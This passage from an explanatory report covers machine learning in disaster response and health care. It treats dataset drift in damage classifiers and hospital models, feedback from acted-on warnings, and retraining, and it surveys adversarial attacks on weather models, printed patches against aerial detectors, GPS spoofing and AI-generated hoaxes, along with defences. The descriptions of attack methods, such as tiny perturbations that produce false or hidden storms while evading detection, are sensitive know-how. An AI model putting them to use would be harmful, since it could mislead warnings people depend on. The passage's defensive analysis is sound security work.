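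By 2023, the test images included more severe storms, floods and fires, and many fewer hurricanes. The Civil Air Patrol had also expanded its use of WaldoAir, a camera system that photographs whatever is below at regular intervals in a grid, whereas a photographer with a handheld camera aims at damage. WaldoAir's share of the images rose from about 50% to 65%, and the share of images showing damage fell. Scheele and colleagues think the camera is part of the reason. If so, the wider use of WaldoAir caused label shift that could be mistaken for a year of milder disasters.

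The mean average precision of the larger of the two classifiers fell only slightly, from 93.8 on the validation images to 92.6 on the test images. This metric measures how well a classifier ranks images that deserve a label above those that don't. The F1 scores for individual labels are much less reassuring.

| F1 score | Validation (2015–2022) | Test (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Any buildings | 0.96 | 0.94 |
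| Any roads | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Buildings with any damage | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Flooded structures | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Damaged trees | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Damaged roads | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The average F1 over all seven damage labels fell from 0.69 to 0.45, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of only 1.2 points in average precision. Common labels such as trees may dominate average precision, or the cut-offs between "yes" and "no" may have suited the older images better. Either way, someone who saw only the average precision would have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

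Part of the fall in F1 occurs because damage is rarer, which lowers precision. Scheele and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the same images without training it on them, and its average F1 on the damage labels fell by 0.10, compared with 0.25 for their classifier. The 0.10 is a rough estimate of the effect of rarer damage. The remaining 0.15 reflects a change of disasters as well as the passing years, because the validation images come from the same disasters as the training images and the test images do not.

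Changes in instruments can also make past records unreliable. Williams, Hansen and colleagues left year-to-year changes in lightning out of their fire model, partly because the only long record they knew of had become unstable as detection equipment changed. The model then missed many fires that dry lightning started in Oregon and Idaho in July 2024. In hospitals, dataset shift can come from changes that are not faults and that the hospital may regard as improvements. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists more sensitive blood tests, new diagnosis codes and routine software updates that quietly redefine a variable.

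### Hospital records and the habits behind them

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, because it was producing spurious alerts. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection now often meant Covid-19.

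Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Between three weeks before and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Hospitals had cancelled operations, so there were fewer of the healthier patients. This explains why a larger share of the remaining patients triggered alerts, but not why the total rose. The study did not measure accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since patients were very ill, but even correct alerts add work for a ward with too few nurses.

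The alert was already weak before the pandemic. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan data from 2018 and 2019, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. The case is at least as much an example of a weak model as of drift, for which it is often cited. Nobody had reason to question the model until the alerts became unbearable.

The problem with such alerts may partly come from the data they learn from. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that a sepsis model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The model apparently relied on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. If a hospital then started giving every new patient a test that doctors used to order only when they suspected sepsis, the order would no longer signal suspicion.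 The model would still treat it as a warning sign, so alerts would rise even though patients were no sicker.

The pandemic also tested models that predict, when a patient arrives at an emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained one such model on 40,309 visits to Southampton General Hospital in England. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen admitted patient higher than a randomly chosen discharged one, fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. Average precision rose over the same period because people with minor injuries stayed away and a larger share of those who came were admitted. But at a fixed recall of 75%, the model gave more false alarms among patients who went home.

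*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, July 2026) tested this kind of model over a much longer period in Perth, Australia. The researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They compared leaving the model unchanged with retraining it every three or six months on all earlier data.

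| Average over 2018–2023 | Never retrained | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Error in beds needed per day | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Gap between predicted and actual admission rates | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

The unretrained model still ranked patients well, with an average AUROC above the 0.860 it had on its training data. But its bed forecasts, which add up the admission probabilities of all patients, were far off. The department saw about 208 patients a day. If the model overestimated each patient's chance of admission by 3.6 percentage points, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would not change, but the hospital would prepare 7.4 beds too many. Researchers who report only AUROC would miss this decay, and most earlier studies of admission models did not report bed errors.

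The decline was gradual at first. The three versions performed similarly in 2018, and most of the gap between them appeared after the third quarter of 2020. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major Covid-19 wave. These results come from one hospital, and a pandemic is not typical of gradual drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, an older comparison that ends before the pandemic, suggests a smaller effect. It estimates that, among 100 intensive-care patients, a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 and used in 2017–2019 would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the 89 without it.

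### When a warning changes the record

Once people act on a model's warnings, its output affects the data engineers will use to retrain it. Suppose a fire agency has 100 days each season with the same dangerous conditions. Without extra crews, a fire would grow large on 20 of them. The model's estimate is therefore 20%, and the agency sends crews whenever the estimate is above 10%. The crews put out three-quarters of these fires while they are small.

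At the end of the season, the record shows 100 warnings and five large fires. The other 95 warnings look like false alarms, but 15 of them enabled crews to stop a fire. If engineers retrain the model on that season alone, it will estimate a 5% risk under these conditions, and the agency will not send out its crews.

| Season | Model's estimate | Crews sent | Large fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 5 |
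| 2 | 5% | No | 20 |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 5 |

The model alternates between warning and not warning, so large fires average 12.5 a season. Without retraining, there would have been five. Retraining on all past data only delays the lapse in warnings. With an archive of 100 similar days and 20 fires from before the crews existed, the estimate falls to 25/200, or 12.5%, after one season and to 30/300, or 10%, after two. The crews then stay at home in the third season.

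In general, if p is the risk without any action, s the share of cases in which people act, and e the share of harm that acting prevents, then

recorded risk = p(1 − s·e).

The agency needs p, but the record contains only the left-hand side of the equation. Engineers who know s and e can solve for p, which here gives the correct value, 0.05/(1 − 0.75) = 20%. But if they believe that crews stop only half the fires, they get 10%, and crews are again not sent out. A trial that withheld crews at random would measure e properly, but it would let some fires grow.

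Acting on a model's warnings can change the data it later learns from, and how much this matters depends on what the model predicts. A model of river levels can safely learn from floods it warned about, because a river gauge records the flood whether or not people leave their homes. This is not safe for a model of deaths or large fires, because the response to a warning can prevent them. The fire record that Williams, Hansen and colleagues use leaves out fires smaller than one square kilometre, so it omits any fire that crews stop before it reaches that size. The Swedish dispatch system is less affected because crews measure the patient's vital signs on arrival, before most treatment, though a faster ambulance could still change those measurements slightly.

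Alerts can also bias the data used to retrain a model. If an alert prompts a doctor to test for a disease, the record will contain more confirmed cases among patients with alerts, and missed cases among other patients will look healthy. Retraining on this record would reinforce the model's old pattern. Relying on a model may change people's judgement too. Finlayson and colleagues cite a breast-screening system that radiologists came to rely on so heavily that they detected less disease themselves, so even switching it off might not restore the earlier standard of care.

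The Perth simulation could not show any of this because no staff saw the predictions. Its finding that retraining helps therefore applies most directly to models whose predictions nobody acts on.

### Retraining by the calendar or on a trigger

A fixed schedule is easy to run and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. In Perth, retraining every three months brought no measurable gain over retraining every six. However, if conditions change just after an update, a model on a six-month schedule will be out of date for almost half a year, which is a long time in an epidemic. Each update may also train the model on corrupted data or on misleading outcomes like those in the fire example.

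Retraining on schedule may also fail to adapt a model enough. Errors in the Perth bed predictions grew over the six years despite regular updates. Williams, Sinha and colleagues point out that each update used all earlier data, which can outweigh a recent shift. The worst quarter, in early 2022, made up only about 4% of the archive by the time it ended. Training only on recent data would adapt the model faster, but a flood agency that did this might exclude the one great flood in its records.

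Engineers can instead select past data by their relevance to the present. *PyroAdapt* (Jiang and Sun, 2026) takes the weather and location data for a new year in California and finds the five most similar cases in the archive for each entry. It then trains an existing fire model further on those cases. When the model could flag only 34 of the state's 666 grid cells a day, it caught 22–23% of the cells with fire, compared with 18.7% after ordinary further training. However, the search cannot supply conditions that have never occurred, because it draws only on past cases and returns five even when none is very similar.

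Triggered retraining starts when monitoring detects a change, so how well it works depends on what is monitored. In Southampton, the model's accuracy showed no clear fall in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the mix of patients had already changed visibly, so a trigger based on accuracy would have fired late. Duckworth and colleagues propose also tracking how much each input contributes to the predictions. The contribution of breathing rate, for example, rose in March 2020. It had also risen in December 2019, possibly because of flu, and that earlier rise would have caused a false alarm if the aim was to detect a lasting change.

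Retraining triggers based on the inputs can fire too often. In all but one quarter in Perth, the mix of patients' complaints on arrival differed from the training data by more than the usual threshold for a large change. An engineer who followed that signal would have started retraining in 2018, when it made little difference. A trigger based on AUROC might not have fired for years while the bed forecasts got worse. For a hospital that uses the model to plan beds, the obvious measure to watch is the error in the bed forecast, which is available soon after each day ends.

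After a sudden change, a retraining trigger may fire in time and still not help, because there is little new data to retrain on. Southampton had only 4,726 visits from the pandemic period by the end of April 2020. Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alert within three to four weeks of its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses complained about too many alerts and not because of a statistical test. Switching the model off was probably better than retraining it, since there was no time to collect and check enough new cases.

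Many changes are planned, so responding to them requires neither a fixed schedule nor a statistical trigger. The Civil Air Patrol knew that it was buying new cameras, and a hospital knows when it will replace its records software. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that technical staff report such changes to the people responsible for the model, and that hospitals introducing a model in a new setting first run it with its output hidden from clinicians. One of the two updates to the Swedish dispatch model was a planned change of this kind.

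## Tampering with sensor data and images

Unlike drift, input tampering is deliberate. An attacker may alter a satellite reading, a photograph or a position signal. Researchers usually study tampering by carrying out attacks themselves. Their results depend heavily on the threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Why a chosen change does more harm than noise

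As before, x is an input, y its correct answer, f the model and L the penalty for a wrong answer. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), y)

as large as possible while keeping its size ‖δ‖ at or below a limit ε. The limit represents how much the attacker can alter, or how much would go unnoticed. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a hurricane over London, instead brings the model's output as close to that answer as the limit allows.

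For a small change, the penalty rises by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where d is the number of values in the input and gᵢ measures how strongly the penalty responds to value i. Suppose that all the g's have the same magnitude g and that each value may move up or down by ε. An attacker who knows the g's can choose every direction so that the effects add up, for a total of dgε. With random directions most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only √d·gε. The chosen change is therefore √d times as strong as noise of the same size.

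A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values (d), so √d is about 390. For a global weather state with 5 million values, the factor is more than 2,200. These factors are rough because real networks are not linear and some inputs matter more than others, but they show why a model can tolerate a lot of noise and still be easy to mislead.

### Hurricane Florence under random noise

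In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) tested a successor to the FourCastNet weather model on a hurricane from September 2018. They added random noise to the forecast's starting state, independently for each of 73 weather variables at every grid point. The noise ranged from 2% to 50% of each variable's standard deviation, and they made 30 forecasts of 84 hours at each noise level.

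With up to 10% noise, the predicted track stayed close to the real one. The track error grew at noise levels of 20% and above, but even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. The model predicted too weak a storm at every noise level, including zero, so noise did not cause this error.

This is reassuring about ordinary measurement error, at least for one storm, but it is very little evidence about tampering.

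Noise with a nonzero average was much more harmful, producing nonsensical forecasts within a few steps. Lizerbram and colleagues suggest that the shifted inputs no longer matched the averages the network uses to rescale its data. But the smallest shift they tried was 2% of each variable's mean. For sea-level pressure, that is about 20 hPa over the whole globe, which any weather centre would notice.

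In another test, the model started from random numbers instead of weather data and produced smooth, coherent pressure maps within 84 hours. A forecaster therefore cannot conclude from a realistic map that the data behind it were sound.

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that random noise in the input barely moves the average forecast of the original FourCastNet weather model. But when they searched for a change that would make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours, the altered forecast ended up closer to that target than to the true weather a day ahead. They set no limit on the size of the change in this test, however, and accept that a meteorologist could readily spot it. Changes restricted to temperature, or to South America, still altered the forecast considerably.

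### False extremes in GenCast

Weather models start from an estimate of the state of the atmosphere on a regular grid, rather than from raw sensor readings. A forecasting centre makes this estimate by combining observations with its previous short-range forecast, a step called data assimilation. The difference between that forecast and the estimate gives a measure of the forecast's error, which meteorologists call background error.

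Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, altered this grid to mislead GenCast, Google's AI ensemble. They assumed an attacker who controls one of the roughly 100 weather satellites that feed ECMWF's system and has a complete copy of the model. One satellite accounts, on average, for more than 1% of the total observation error, so they capped the added noise well below that, at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. They also required the noise to average zero for each variable.

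They picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the grid for two days before that time to produce an extreme at the chosen place and time. An extreme here is a departure from the seasonal norm larger than a threshold based on the 99th percentile of past yearly maxima.

| | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
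| Average noise needed for a false extreme | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | below 0.05% |
| Average increase at the 0.25% limit | 30.7 m/s | 24.6°C | 221 mm in 12 hours |
| Attacks caught by an idealised test | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

For Florence, FourCastNetv2 tolerated noise of up to 10% of each variable's full natural variation, whereas these percentages are relative to the much smaller error of a short-range forecast. The comparison is loose because the models and goals differ, but the gap is in the direction that the √d argument predicts.

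These percentages measure the size of the added noise, not the share of readings altered. The attack can change values all over the globe, because a polar-orbiting satellite passes over each point about twice a day. An attacker would probably do better to aim for less than the largest possible effect, because a forecaster who saw a city's temperature jump by 24.6°C would suspect a fault.

Hiding a real storm is more dangerous than inventing one, because people who get no warning stay where they are. Imgrund and colleagues tried to hide past events by altering the grid two and a half days before each peak. GenCast had correctly forecast heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan, which struck Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in 2020. After the alteration, its forecast no longer showed that rain in the target region. The intermediate steps of the forecast looked plausible, because the storm dropped its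 rain over the ocean and weakened before it reached land.

For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, researchers lowered the predicted wind near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast, and the forecast track moved to the new point. Their attempt to hide the European heatwave of 2006 was less convincing because it left parts of the North Sea region at 5 to 10°C, implausibly cold for a hot summer. Three chosen events show that concealment is possible, but not how often it would work.

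### Whether a weather centre would notice

Weather centres already check whether readings agree with neighbouring readings and with the latest forecast. These checks target natural errors, which are usually much larger than the changes in this study. Imgrund and colleagues therefore assumed, unrealistically, that the defender knows exactly how much natural error the grid contains, and tested whether the total variation was larger than it should be. The test caught at most 3.1% of their attacks, but more than 95% of wind and rain attacks by two older methods, which need far more noise.

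However, the conditions were ideal in only one respect. The test measures the amount of noise, not its arrangement, and a change computed to create a storm in the forecast is not arranged at random. A test that checked for such arrangements might detect more of these changes. Imgrund and colleagues did not try one, so their conclusion that statistical detection is not viable goes further than their evidence.

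### What a real attacker would need

The attacker in this study has the model's weights, which is realistic for the many leading weather models whose developers publish them. Without the weights, an attacker would have to learn the model's behaviour by trial and error. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this kind of attack, would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. An attacker could also imitate a private model using its published forecasts, but that would be slow too.

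The assumption that an attacker has access to the grid is harder to accept. A satellite operator can change its own satellite's measurements, but the forecasting centre then blends them with everyone else's. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their low limit allows for this, but having 1% of the influence on the grid is different from placing a precise pattern across 5 million values. The search also starts from the finished grid, which doesn't exist until after the satellite's data have arrived, so a real attacker would have to guess what the grid will be.

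Forecasts are also updated throughout the two days before an event, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception from one update to the next, although errors carried over from earlier updates might help. Imgrund and colleagues expect future systems to forecast directly from raw observations, in which case the attacker would no longer have to get tampered data through data assimilation.

Finally, they attacked a coarse version of GenCast, with grid cells one degree wide (over 100 km near the equator), and judged success by the median of five ensemble members. Forecasters normally have many more members. Even if the median showed no storm, a few members might still show one, and a careful forecaster would want to know why.

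The study provides strong evidence that GenCast is sensitive to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in its starting grid, but much weaker evidence that someone who controls one satellite could make those changes.

Some attacks bypass the sensors. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters GraphCast's finished forecast before separate software extracts cyclone tracks from it. For ten major cyclones, the software reproduced 75% of the intended false tracks, counting a track as reproduced if at least half of its positions matched. With so few storms, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. The attacker needs access to files inside the forecasting chain, so this is more an ordinary computer security problem than a weakness in the forecasting model itself.

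### Printed patterns seen from the air

An attacker who can't access the data can alter the scene instead. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patterns that lower a detector's confidence score for cars, then printed them and photographed them from above. In digital images, strips placed around the car worked best, cutting the score by 85.51% on average. Outdoors, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof worked best, cutting the score by 66% to 80%.

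The attacker again knew everything about the detector, YOLOv3, a fairly old model. Whether a lower score means a missed car also depends on where the operator sets the cut-off.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found a much weaker effect. They required each pattern to use only colours their printer could reproduce, to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle, and to contain no detail too fine for the camera to record. They compared each pattern with a control of the same size. In simulation, no pattern raised the failure rate of any of four detectors by more than 2.6 percentage points over the control. Most of the patterns' apparent success against the detectors came from putting an object on the vehicle. Some of the drop Woo and Lee measured may have the same cause.

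Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable in simulation, but printed decals had no detectable effect in the physical test. That test was too small to contradict the simulation, which had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, because it could rule out only rates above 13.3%. Shrestha and colleagues cite conflicting findings from other researchers. Du and colleagues reported that printed patches did mislead an overhead car detector, while Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such attacks are much harder in practice than earlier work implied.

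Decals are a greater threat to low-flying drones than to satellites because drones capture more detail. Shrestha and colleagues used images with 5.6 cm pixels, in which a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. In the Florida drone images described earlier, the same decal would be between 8 and 121 pixels wide. In a satellite image with half-metre pixels, it would be only 4 pixels wide, too few to hold much of a pattern.

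These experiments involved vehicles. Hiding a neighbourhood's damage from a mapping system in the same way would mean covering many roofs, and a crew on the ground would notice the deception immediately. An attacker who wants to misdirect a rescue might find it easier to send a false report.

### Satellite positioning on relief flights

A drone that finds a stranded person also has to report where that person is. Jamming drowns out satellite positioning signals with radio noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the receiver calculates a wrong position without any sign of a fault. A spoofed drone may recognise the person correctly but report a location that sends the crew to the wrong street.

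Spoofing that shifted the recorded position of every image could also harm models that combine images with maps, much as the accidental misalignment in Florida did.

After the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the Indian Air Force flew in rescue teams and supplies. ThePrint, citing unnamed sources, reported that crews encountered GPS spoofing and switched to inertial navigation. In Business Standard's *Myanmar quake*, an unnamed government source said the crews had thwarted a spoofing attempt early.

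In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, the air force mentioned only "degraded GPS availability" and added that Mandalay airport had announced the possibility in advance and that every mission went as planned. Mathrubhumi's headline, *IAF denies GPS spoofing claims during Myanmar relief effort*, presents this as a denial, though the quoted statement doesn't mention spoofing. The advance notice is also more consistent with interference across the whole area than with an attack aimed at relief flights.

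These were crewed transport aircraft, and a small drone would have less to fall back on. Inertial navigation calculates position from the aircraft's own acceleration and rotation, so false radio signals cannot affect it, but its errors build up quickly. A constant error a in the measured acceleration causes a position error of

½at²

after time t. If a is 0.01 m/s², the error is 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. A drone with cheap motion sensors could probably use them to get home, but not to report a survivor's address after a long flight.

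### Incidents outside the laboratory

Nobody has publicly documented a disaster in which tampered input misled a machine learning system. The GenCast, GraphCast and vehicle results all come from researchers attacking their own copies of a model. The Myanmar flights are the closest case, but they involved navigation equipment rather than machine learning, and the evidence for spoofing comes from anonymous sources.

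In September 2014, attackers compromised four websites of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and temporarily disrupted its satellite imagery feeds, according to Arif and colleagues. The attack interrupted the flow of data, and an interruption is easier to notice than false data.

A case in Paris provides better evidence of false readings, though it did not involve a disaster. On 6 and 15 April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport recorded sudden evening spikes. On 15 April, the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The prediction market Polymarket was using this sensor to settle bets on the day's highest temperature.

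Météo-France, the national weather service, told DL News that it had filed a complaint because of physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. Users of a weather forum suspected a hairdryer, but Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim (2026) reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the exact cause was unconfirmed and that one bettor won $14,000 from the first spike. If this was tampering, it required no knowledge of a model or control of a satellite, and a modest prize was enough to motivate it.

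### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training prepares a model for tampering by showing it altered inputs during training. Where ordinary training minimises the average penalty, adversarial training adjusts the model's numbers θ to minimise the average of the worst penalties within the limit,

average over past cases of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's search, which engineers have to repeat for each training example as the model changes. If each search takes ten steps, and each step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training update, training takes about 11 times as much computation. That may be practical for a small image classifier, but Imgrund and colleagues think it would probably take too much computation for a global weather model, or reduce accuracy so much that the model loses its advantage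 over traditional forecasts. They recommend that developers at least test new models against attacks like theirs, since an attack that needs more noise to mislead a model is also easier to detect.

Adversarial training protects only against the kind of change used in training. A model trained against faint noise across the whole image may still fail when a printed sheet covers a roof. The search for harmful changes also starts from images of past disasters, so it gives no assurance about images from a town that looks different. A shortage of examples makes this worse. *ARMOR* (2026) proposes a form of robust training for aerial object detection when data are scarce.

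If a damage classifier is built on a fixed pretrained network, adversarially training only the final stage would probably give limited protection, because the fixed network would remain as sensitive to tampered images as before.

### A guarantee from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing protects a classifier with a mathematical guarantee rather than by training it on known attacks. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small alteration to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution overlaps almost entirely with the old one and the vote can't change much.

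Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.32.

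If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this guarantee covers only small changes. An alteration of size 0.32, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about 0.0008, or a fifth of one step on the usual 256-level scale. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover even that, and a printed patch is a far larger change.

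Adding more noise doesn't necessarily help, because it also makes the image harder to classify. If doubling σ to 0.5 lowered pA to 0.7 and raised pB to 0.3, R would fall to 0.26. Smoothing is also slow. With 1,000 noisy copies per building, a map of 10,000 buildings needs 10 million classifications. The system can only estimate pA and pB from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

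Smoothing guarantees that a network's answer will stay the same, which is of little use if the answer is wrong. Networks labelled destroyed buildings in Bata as intact without any attack, and smoothing could have certified those labels as stable. Imgrund and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no certifiably robust models were available for weather forecasting.

### Signed data

A digital signature lets a receiver check where data came from and whether anyone has altered it in transit. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a tag from the data. If someone changes the data without the key, the tag no longer matches it.

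Galileo, Europe's satellite positioning system, offers a free service for authenticating its navigation messages. The satellites broadcast a tag with each message and release the key for that tag a little later. A receiver stores the tag before the key is public, when a forger could not have produced it, and checks it once the key arrives. The service protects against forged navigation messages but not against jamming.

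Authentication also does not stop someone from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them. A receiver works out its position from the time signals take to arrive, and radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second. A delayed copy can therefore carry a valid tag and still give a false distance. Receivers need separate timing checks to catch this.

Signatures on weather observations would stop an outsider from altering them between the satellite and the forecasting centre. Signing the forecast files as well would make the GraphCast attack harder. But signatures don't help if the attacker operates the satellite, a possibility that Imgrund and colleagues consider. They also wouldn't have helped in Paris, because the station would have signed the warm reading too.

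Using only trusted sources would reduce these risks but also reduce accuracy. Imgrund and colleagues count 14 weather satellites operated by European agencies and 49 operated by US agencies. A European centre that trusted only European satellites would give up most of its data to guard against an attack that nobody has yet seen.

### Comparing independent sources

Data from other sources helped expose the problem in Paris. Members of a French weather association flagged both spikes to Météo-France, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company monitors the airport station for insurance contracts. NPR (2026) published a comparison with another sensor in the city that clearly shows the anomaly.

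A second measurement is a useful check only if the same interference cannot affect both. The airport's humidity reading fell abruptly as the temperature rose, which Hallali considered suspicious. But warming air from 16.9 to 21.9°C lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter even when the warming is natural. An automatic check that only tested whether the two readings were physically consistent might have accepted both. Readings from a station several kilometres away are a much better check.

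Cross-checks work best against crude tampering. If two stations normally differ by about 1°C, a sudden difference of 5°C stands out. The changes in the GenCast study are far smaller than the normal disagreement between neighbouring sensors, so comparing readings one by one would not reveal them. Similarly, comparing a drone's satellite position with its motion sensors exposes a sudden jump, but a slow shift can look like ordinary inertial error. Matching the camera's view against a map provides a further check, but it is less reliable where the disaster has changed the landmarks.

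Forecasters can also compare the outputs of different models. A change tuned to GenCast may have little effect on a physics-based model, even if both start from the same altered grid, though Imgrund and colleagues did not test this. They considered running a physics-based forecast only when the AI model predicts an extreme, but pointed out that this would miss a storm hidden by the tampering, because nothing would trigger the check. An agency that always runs both models would avoid that problem.

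An agency whose models disagree would still have to decide which forecast to use. Disagreement is a reason to examine the observations behind the forecasts, but it is not proof of tampering. An agency that always chose the physics-based forecast would have been wrong about London's record heat in July 2022.

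## False reports and poisoned data

Emergency services must take reports from strangers, who can lie. A false call, post or picture during an emergency takes up attention and may send a crew to the wrong place. It can also poison a model if engineers later use it to train or update the model.

*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes false reports by their target. Some people use the emergency services to harm a person. Others target the service itself, submitting false reports that its operators believe, until the operators can no longer tell which reports are true.

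### Hoax calls and call floods

In swatting, a caller falsely reports a bomb, shooting or hostage-taking so that armed police rush to someone's address. The practice predates convincing AI voices. One Californian teenager made more than 375 hoax and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the Associated Press article *Calif. man sentenced to 4 years in prison*. His calls made police and dispatchers unavailable for other emergencies.

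In August 2026, a caller used an AI-generated voice to make a bomb threat against a high school in Wheatland, California, according to KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (2026). Dog teams from an air force base and several agencies searched the campus and found nothing, and the school cancelled classes. After a later anonymous call, police swept the campuses again and judged the threat not credible, and the schools opened. Messages to families from Nicole Newman, the district's superintendent, don't mention AI, so the evidence that the voice was synthetic comes from the news report.

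At least 11 Colorado schools received bomb threats by phone and email on one day in January 2026, but MCAC's *Colorado Division of Homeland Security investigates school threats* (2026) describes a link to AI only as possible.

The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) gives some idea of how common swatting is. Of 766 emergency communications staff and contacts who answered its survey, 641 had dealt with at least one such call in the past year and 65 with none. The other 60 could not give a number, partly because their logging software was too old. The survey was voluntary, and people who had dealt with hoaxes may have been more likely to answer.

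The survey is much less informative about AI. The report counts 262 encounters with AI-generated voices, which would be 34% of respondents if no one reported more than one. KBIA reports that about 14% were targeted with AI tools. The two figures may measure different things. The count of 262 also depends on what dispatchers thought they heard, and they can mistake a bad line for a synthetic voice and will miss a synthetic voice that sounds human.

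A flood of calls can disrupt emergency services even if the calls are not convincing. On 4 August 2024, robocalls disrupted 911 centres in at least seven central Texas counties and affected 21 police, fire and medical agencies, according to KUT's *Hackers attacked the Austin area's 911 call system on Sunday* (2024). The regional body that runs the system learned of the attack at about 1 p.m., traced the calls to AT&T numbers, worked with the company to disconnect them, and restored normal service at about 8 p.m. KUT does not report any use of AI.

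AI voices could make a flood of fake calls worse by keeping each operator on the line longer. An operator who recognises a robocall in 15 seconds can clear 240 an hour, but if she has to question a convincing voice for three minutes, she can clear only 20. These figures illustrate a possible attack, and the Texas case is not an example of it.

### Fabricated images

In December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England, with no reported damage. A picture that appeared to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster then spread online. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, delaying 32 services, according to 1News (2025). 1News called the picture a suspected AI image, and a government minister later said it was AI-generated.

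In two smaller cases, people sent fake pictures to their families. Police1 reported that in October 2025, police in Round Rock, Texas, received two 911 calls after teenagers sent their parents AI-made pictures of an intruder at home. In April 2026, a man in Qinghai, China, sent his wife a fake picture of himself in the Yellow River, and police launched a full-scale search. The details of the Qinghai case are less certain because they come from a machine-written summary of press reports, OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026).

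The fake videos of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 were far more numerous. Agence France-Presse found dozens of them, and South China Morning Post's *Fake AI videos clog social media* (2025) reports that they drew attention away from safety information. These reports are good evidence that the fakes circulated, but weaker evidence that they changed what anyone did.

Looking at an image may not reveal that it is fake. Several major British news outlets published two pictures of an earthquake in Afghanistan that were probably AI-made, and removed them after a fact-checking charity contacted them, according to Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*. A classifier that only checks for collapsed buildings would presumably have accepted them too. Timing can be a better clue. EBU's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*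 notes that many videos of the supposed aftermath appeared before or just as the storm arrived. Software can compare a post's time with the storm's arrival without analysing the footage.

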